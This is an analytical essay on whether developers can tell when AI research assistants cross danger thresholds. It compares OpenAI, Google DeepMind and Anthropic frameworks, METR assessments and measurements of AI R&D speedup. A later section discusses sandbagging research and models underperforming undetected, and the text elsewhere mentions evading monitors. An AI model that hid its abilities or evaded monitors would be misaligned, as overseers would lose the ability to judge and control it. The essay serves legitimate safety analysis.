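The order in which Astra crossed OpenAI's thresholds doesn't depend on a common scale. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was too weak to be dangerous at hacking, but still judged it too weak to automate AI research. Astra also still couldn't match a published training method that it apparently remembered. Developers therefore can't count on an assistant becoming an expert safety researcher before it gains any dangerous abilities. However, skill at hacking is still far short of the ability to take control that worries Carlsmith.

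This case supports the first view fairly well. OpenAI tested each danger separately, so it knew which argument had failed. Its researchers could keep using Astra under new restrictions. OpenAI tightened access to the model's weights, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and arranged for the system to alert people who could stop it. These controls were meant to guard against hacking, but they also apply to safety researchers who only want to fine-tune small models.

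Supporters of the second view want an assistant that improves at research without improving at hacking. Astra wasn't built that way, so it provides little evidence about whether such an assistant is possible.

The most useful evidence for the third view is how much Chen and colleagues got out of Opus 4.8 when it was no longer the strongest model available. Part of the gain came from the software around the model. On the tendency to give in to users, five copies closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. In a separate comparison, they closed 29.4% with a survey of published methods and 20.7% without it. Neither change involved retraining the model. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the two full setups (23.3% and 29.4%), which should have done equally well, differ by about six points, as much as sharing results seemed to add.

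Chen and colleagues also had a model train a slightly stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and brought the model's score on a behavioral audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 examples. If weak assistants can do this for much stronger models, developers have less reason to risk using strong ones. But Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, so the experiment didn't test a large gap. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing directly for that audit score, so the 65% may overstate how well the training worked.

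By the central estimates in *TasteVal*, a team that stayed with Opus 4.8 instead of using Opus 5.5 would need nearly three times as much computing time to reach the same result. For judging proposals, the team so far seems to lose little by staying with Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 was the only newer model to beat chance on *TASTE*, and it did so narrowly.

That is awkward for the fourth view. Its supporters want stronger assistants mainly to find out sooner whether the next model is safe. Much of that work consists of judgments like the ones in *TASTE*, but the assistants have improved most at work with a quick, reliable score. They could still help indirectly, as Carlsmith hopes, if researchers use them to build better tests that turn some questions of judgment into questions that can be scored.

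### The missing experiment

All these comparisons mix several changes together. Astra differs from Sol in its training data, its reinforcement learning and probably much else, so the results don't show which change made it a better hacker, or whether the same change made it a better researcher. A developer deciding whether to add a notes file needs to know how the file affects both hacking and research ability.

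An experiment to find out would hold the model fixed and change one thing:

1. Take one model, in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous tasks, so that refusals don't hide its abilities.
2. Measure how well it does safety research, including work with a clear score and work that depends on judgment. Measure its hacking, its ability to evade monitors, and its skill at building more capable AI.
3. Add a single improvement, such as the shared forum, a larger token budget or fine-tuning on research tasks.
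4. Repeat all the tests with everything else unchanged.

Three studies have each measured how a change affects an assistant's research or its danger, but not both. Chen and colleagues removed the forum and the survey and measured only the effect on safety research. AISI measured how much a larger token budget lengthened the time horizon, but only for hacking. Jaffe and Sherburn used software that made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, and found that it used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% higher cost. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the software may not have made the model a better researcher, and they didn't test whether it made the model more dangerous.

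With both measurements, a developer could work out how much research a given margin of safety will buy. Let r be the gain in research from an improvement, g the gain in dangerous ability, and m the room left below the danger threshold, all counted in doublings of the time horizon. If the ratio between the gains stays the same as improvements add up, the research gain available before the margin runs out is

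m × r / g

After its first test, the invented model from earlier had room for 2.5 more doublings in hacking before the argument would fail. If a forum adds one doubling in research and half a doubling in hacking, improvements like it could add five doublings in research within that room. If a larger token budget adds half a doubling in research and one in hacking, improvements like it could add only 1.25, so a team with both options should use the forum first.

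It is hard in practice to get figures precise enough to use. The hacking tests would need to leave room for scores to rise or fall, so the institute's hardest network wouldn't work for Sol, which always fails there, or for Astra, which always succeeds. Research tests need many different tasks, because most of the uncertainty in *TasteVal* came from differences between its eight tasks, and repeating them wouldn't remove it. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build. Fine-tuning would also need a comparison group, trained for just as long on unrelated material, to show whether research training in particular had raised the dangerous skill.

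The answer will probably differ by danger. A survey of papers on honesty training should barely help someone attack a network, so g could be close to zero. For automated AI research, r and g may be nearly equal, because choosing experiments well is useful whatever the experiments are for.

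## Whether developers can tell when a research assistant has crossed a threshold

If an assistant's research ability and the danger from automated AI research grow together, a developer can't avoid the danger by choosing carefully which improvements to make. It has to notice that the assistant is becoming dangerous while there is still time to act. People who favor testing at full strength think this is possible, while those who favor weaker models are less sure, so they want a large safety margin. Automated research is an awkward case because the research team is hoping for the same high scores that would signal danger.

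### What counts as crossing

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps the company as much as giving every researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have. It reaches the higher "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

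The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets two levels. One depends on whether AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. The other depends on whether a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is whether the rate of AI progress has doubled, compared with both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The doubling counts only if automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

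| Company | What the model can do | What has happened to AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | No separate test |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperform human research scientists | A new generation in a fifth of the time |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Replace any team working on AI capabilities | Substantially faster than in the past |
| Anthropic (2026) | Replace all research staff | Twice as fast |

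An inability argument is about what a model can do, but a company that measures the pace of progress learns only what its models have already done in one organization with a certain amount of computing power.

OpenAI's High level is much lower than the others, yet the company judged GPT-6 Astra to be below it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figure that in November its research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The rating and the figure can both be right, because a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a good engineer's. But the rating then depends on how much less, which is hard to measure.

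### Why doubling output doesn't double progress

Anthropic explains its second test with the example of a company that, in a normal year, triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Algorithmic research would normally take three years to do that, so it has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

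Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a faster researcher with the same computers soon has to wait for them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic research ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, tripling the speed of research takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates that researchers' productivity must rise by a factor of 4 to 9, depending on how large the overall speedup is and how much of it comes from AI. She then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She means that each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day, which is worth more than having ten researchers who must coordinate.

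Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that technical staff thought their productivity had risen about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, these figures imply that the fourfold gain made progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

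The disagreement matters because staff have since reported larger gains. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic of a roughly 12-fold gain with its internal models. She estimates that this is enough to double progress, but under the same assumption about powers, Anthropic's April estimate implies that progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast. A company could therefore know exactly how much faster its researchers work without knowing whether it had crossed its own threshold.

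Anthropic doesn't know exactly how much AI has raised its researchers' productivity. For *When AI builds itself*, it polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

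### How Anthropic's wording changed

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it split this threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

The February 2026 rewrite has no entry-level threshold for research. It describes dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant AI progress, which is much harder to double.

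In July, Anthropic also decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they made research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate the same. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall rate is some evidence that it hasn't started.

That is a sensible way to watch for a runaway process, but it leaves a gap in the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In this example, the model can double the speed of research, but something else, such as a shortage of chips, hides the effect. If the shortage ends, or someone with more computing power steals the model, progress could speed up without any change to the model. Staying below the July threshold therefore doesn't show that a company's model can't accelerate research dramatically.

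Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It describes the April changes as mostly clarifications, and nothing in the changelog suggests that it changed the threshold to keep a particular model below it. But revising the threshold three times in five months makes it harder to track how close Anthropic's models are to reaching it.

### Tests that models no longer fail

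Anthropic used to rely on research tasks that a model would have to pass before it could plausibly automate AI research. As long as models failed these tasks, the company could make a conventional inability argument. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it was warning that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

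Two months later the tests had almost stopped working. The table shows results for three tasks from the Anthropic system card. Anthropic gives its human benchmarks as the hours a skilled person would need.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 190× | 399× | 300× in 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 52× | 4× in 4 to 8 hours |
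| Writing a compiler for a new language | 66% of hard tests passed | 77% | 90% in 40 hours |

The compiler task was the only one on which Mythos Preview still fell short of the 40-hour level. Anthropic concluded that the set of tasks no longer provided evidence that the model was below the threshold.

The test scores also depended on the scaffold, the software used to run the model. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The higher score passed the 40-hour benchmark and beat Mythos Preview's score with the standard scaffold. A developer who saw only the lower score would have thought that Opus 4.6 fell short even of what a person can do in eight hours.

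Outside testers have the same difficulty. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judged in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Passing these tests doesn't show that a model can automate AI research, because the tasks have clear goals and quick scoring, unlike most of a research team's work. But to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer has to point to tasks it fails, and Anthropic had almost no such tasks left.

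### Relying on the people who use the model

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on its own experience using the model. The official responsible for its scaling policy talked to staff, watched their work, and judged that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code until it got a lucky measurement. In another, a user asked it twice to check the facts in a tutorial and still found errors. The company had people working on such faults for months and didn't believe better elicitation would generally fix them.

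Some of Anthropic's staff were less sure. Of 18 people surveyed, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

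The answer about scaffolding matters most for a research assistant. Three months is no longer than the shortest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports, and a research team would spend that time improving its scaffolding anyway. If those four people were right, the model could have gone from clearly below an entry-level employee to about equal to one without any new training. This would not have crossed the threshold, because replacing an entry-level employee is well short of replacing the whole research staff, but it would have brought the model closer to it.

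METR had already criticized this kind of evidence when it reviewed the February Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6. METR found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument left out the possibility that a model could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate all of it.

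METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey.

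So the claim of inability was probably true, but Anthropic hadn't shown that it was. METR was persuaded partly because months had passed and nothing had happened. A developer can't wait for that kind of evidence when deciding whether to start using a new assistant.

### Measuring the pace of progress

If tests of a single model no longer help, a company can look for signs that its research as a whole is speeding up. Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index for this purpose, using scores from hundreds of benchmarks. In April it found that its best models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the two periods. Few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so that model's position on the index was uncertain.

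Those figures could easily have meant that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The company concluded that it hadn't, because people involved in the recent advances said AI hadn't helped significantly, but it couldn't publish the details. Staff had also claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, but each contribution turned out to be smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind.

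Anthropic also pointed out that the index is backward-looking, since any AI help in building Mythos Preview had come from older models. This is correct, but it also means the index couldn't show that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. A research assistant's effect on progress shows up only months later, in the models that people build with it.

By August the estimates were close to the threshold. Anthropic's public Risk Report put the speedup from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its November review of that section of the report, METR agreed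 that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, though it thought they might have crossed the threshold.

The fullest measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The table takes METR's estimates from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

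| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or its models may be less tuned to public benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. That is consistent with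 what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview in April.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its account of how it reached them. METR also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

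### The finding in November 2026

In a November 2 filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded from METR's results and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. By the end of November, as Zinner reported, Anthropic had declared the threshold met because of models it expects to build. Its policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

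AI still seems some way from passing the other half of the test, replacing the research staff. METR thinks it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, according to which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, but works fully autonomously in none of the categories measured.

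Developers making an inability argument about automated research can therefore now claim only that the model can't do the whole job, not that it can't speed the job up dramatically. METR had accused Anthropic in February of overlooking the possibility of such a speedup.

Whether the warning came in time depends on what people expected from it. Anthropic announced the crossing in advance, which would have been impossible with an alarm based only on past progress. But by METR's central estimate, the company had by then already made about two years of progress in one. The earliest sign was Anthropic's admission, first made when it released Claude Opus 4.5, that it was losing confidence that it could rule the threshold out, rather than a test result.

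Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. If METR is right, the next warning will have to come sooner, because when progress is twice as fast, a Risk Report every six months covers as much change as a yearly one used to.

### A model that holds back

These methods all assume that the model isn't sandbagging. Fine-tuning may expose sandbagging, because it rewards the model for right answers whatever its reason for withholding them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether sandbagging could be detected in a game between two teams. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The other team couldn't reliably work out which ones. Some of the sandbagging models imitated a weaker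 model too well for testers to notice from their answers. Looking at the models' internal activity was more promising, but the first team could defeat that too.

Training worked much better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

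That ambiguity matters little for an inability argument. The developer needs to know how well the model can do, and can use the higher score whether the model was hiding the ability or had never been shown what the testers wanted. The result is encouraging for tests with known answers. It is weaker evidence about models that learn to sandbag by themselves, because people trained these models to sandbag and might have produced a habit that is easy to remove.

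It also helps least with long research tasks, where developers now need it most. A tester can write a correct answer to an exam question, but producing a correct demonstration of a month of original research takes a lot of work, and experts may disagree about whether it is any good. Most of the tasks that still separate models from Anthropic's senior researchers are of this kind.

GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when testers push it to, which makes the problem more pressing. Nothing suggests Astra did this in its AI research tests, but OpenAI can't treat a low score as reliable just because its monitors noticed nothing unusual. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company should respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by replacing the measured score with a cautious upper bound. For Astra's research rating, that would mean either training the model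 on research tasks or assuming it is better at them than it looked.

Measuring the pace of progress partly avoids the problem of a model that secretly does mediocre research. Such a model isn't speeding up AI development, so a company that measures a slow pace has measured correctly. But the company would underestimate the model's ability, which could appear suddenly if the model stopped holding back or if someone else trained it to try harder. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic assesses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model underperforms a little across a lot of work, as a separate danger. It considers catastrophic harm from this likely to be prevented, at least where the cause is misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in particular situations.

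### Treating doubt as a crossing

Developers can reply that they don't need to know exactly when a model crosses the threshold. They can set the threshold well below the dangerous level and treat a model as having crossed it whenever they can't show otherwise. OpenAI has done this for hacking, where it applied its Critical level to ability it couldn't rule out. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale in February, when it published a case against sabotage for Opus 4.6 that its policy would have required only after the model crossed the threshold.

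This rule is the best answer to most of the problems above. Saturated tests, small surveys and possible sandbagging all make a developer less certain, which under the rule leads to more caution. The developer also has less reason to argue about whether a result of 1.97 counts as below a threshold of 2.

The rule makes developers lose the inability argument much sooner, though. METR's overall range runs from 1.3 to 3 around a central estimate of 2, so its upper end is 1.5 times the center. A developer with equally uncertain estimates who went by the upper end would have to treat progress as doubled once its central estimate reached about 1.33. Going by its April figures, Anthropic might already have reached that point with Mythos Preview, when it still judged itself below the threshold.

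An early threshold also helps only if the company can tell when a model is approaching it. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is an observed speedup that lasts several months. If each new generation takes four weeks, three could appear during three months of waiting for confirmation. The alternative sign, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning, but detecting it requires the kind of test that is becoming too easy for models. Anthropic has suggested adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and lead to milder precautions, but has not yet set any for automated research.

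A company's willingness to declare that a research assistant has crossed a threshold depends partly on what it must do next. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for stronger security at the High level. At the Critical level, the company has to stop further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. A company unsure whether its system had reached the Critical level would have a strong commercial reason to decide that it had not.

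Anthropic's policy requires less. Once the threshold is crossed, the company must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. It has to delay development only in some circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or when they all have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic therefore has less to lose by honestly declaring that it has crossed the threshold, which may be one reason it could do so in November. The declaration by itself also changes little about how the company's researchers use their assistants.

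If a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold for hacking, it can restrict what customers may do with the model and keep using it internally. That doesn't work for automated research, because the company's own use is the source of the danger. To act as though the assistant had crossed the threshold, the company would have to limit the assistant's computing power, slow the projects it works on, or keep people in charge of decisions it could make faster. Each of these would give up some of the usefulness the company wanted from a stronger assistant.
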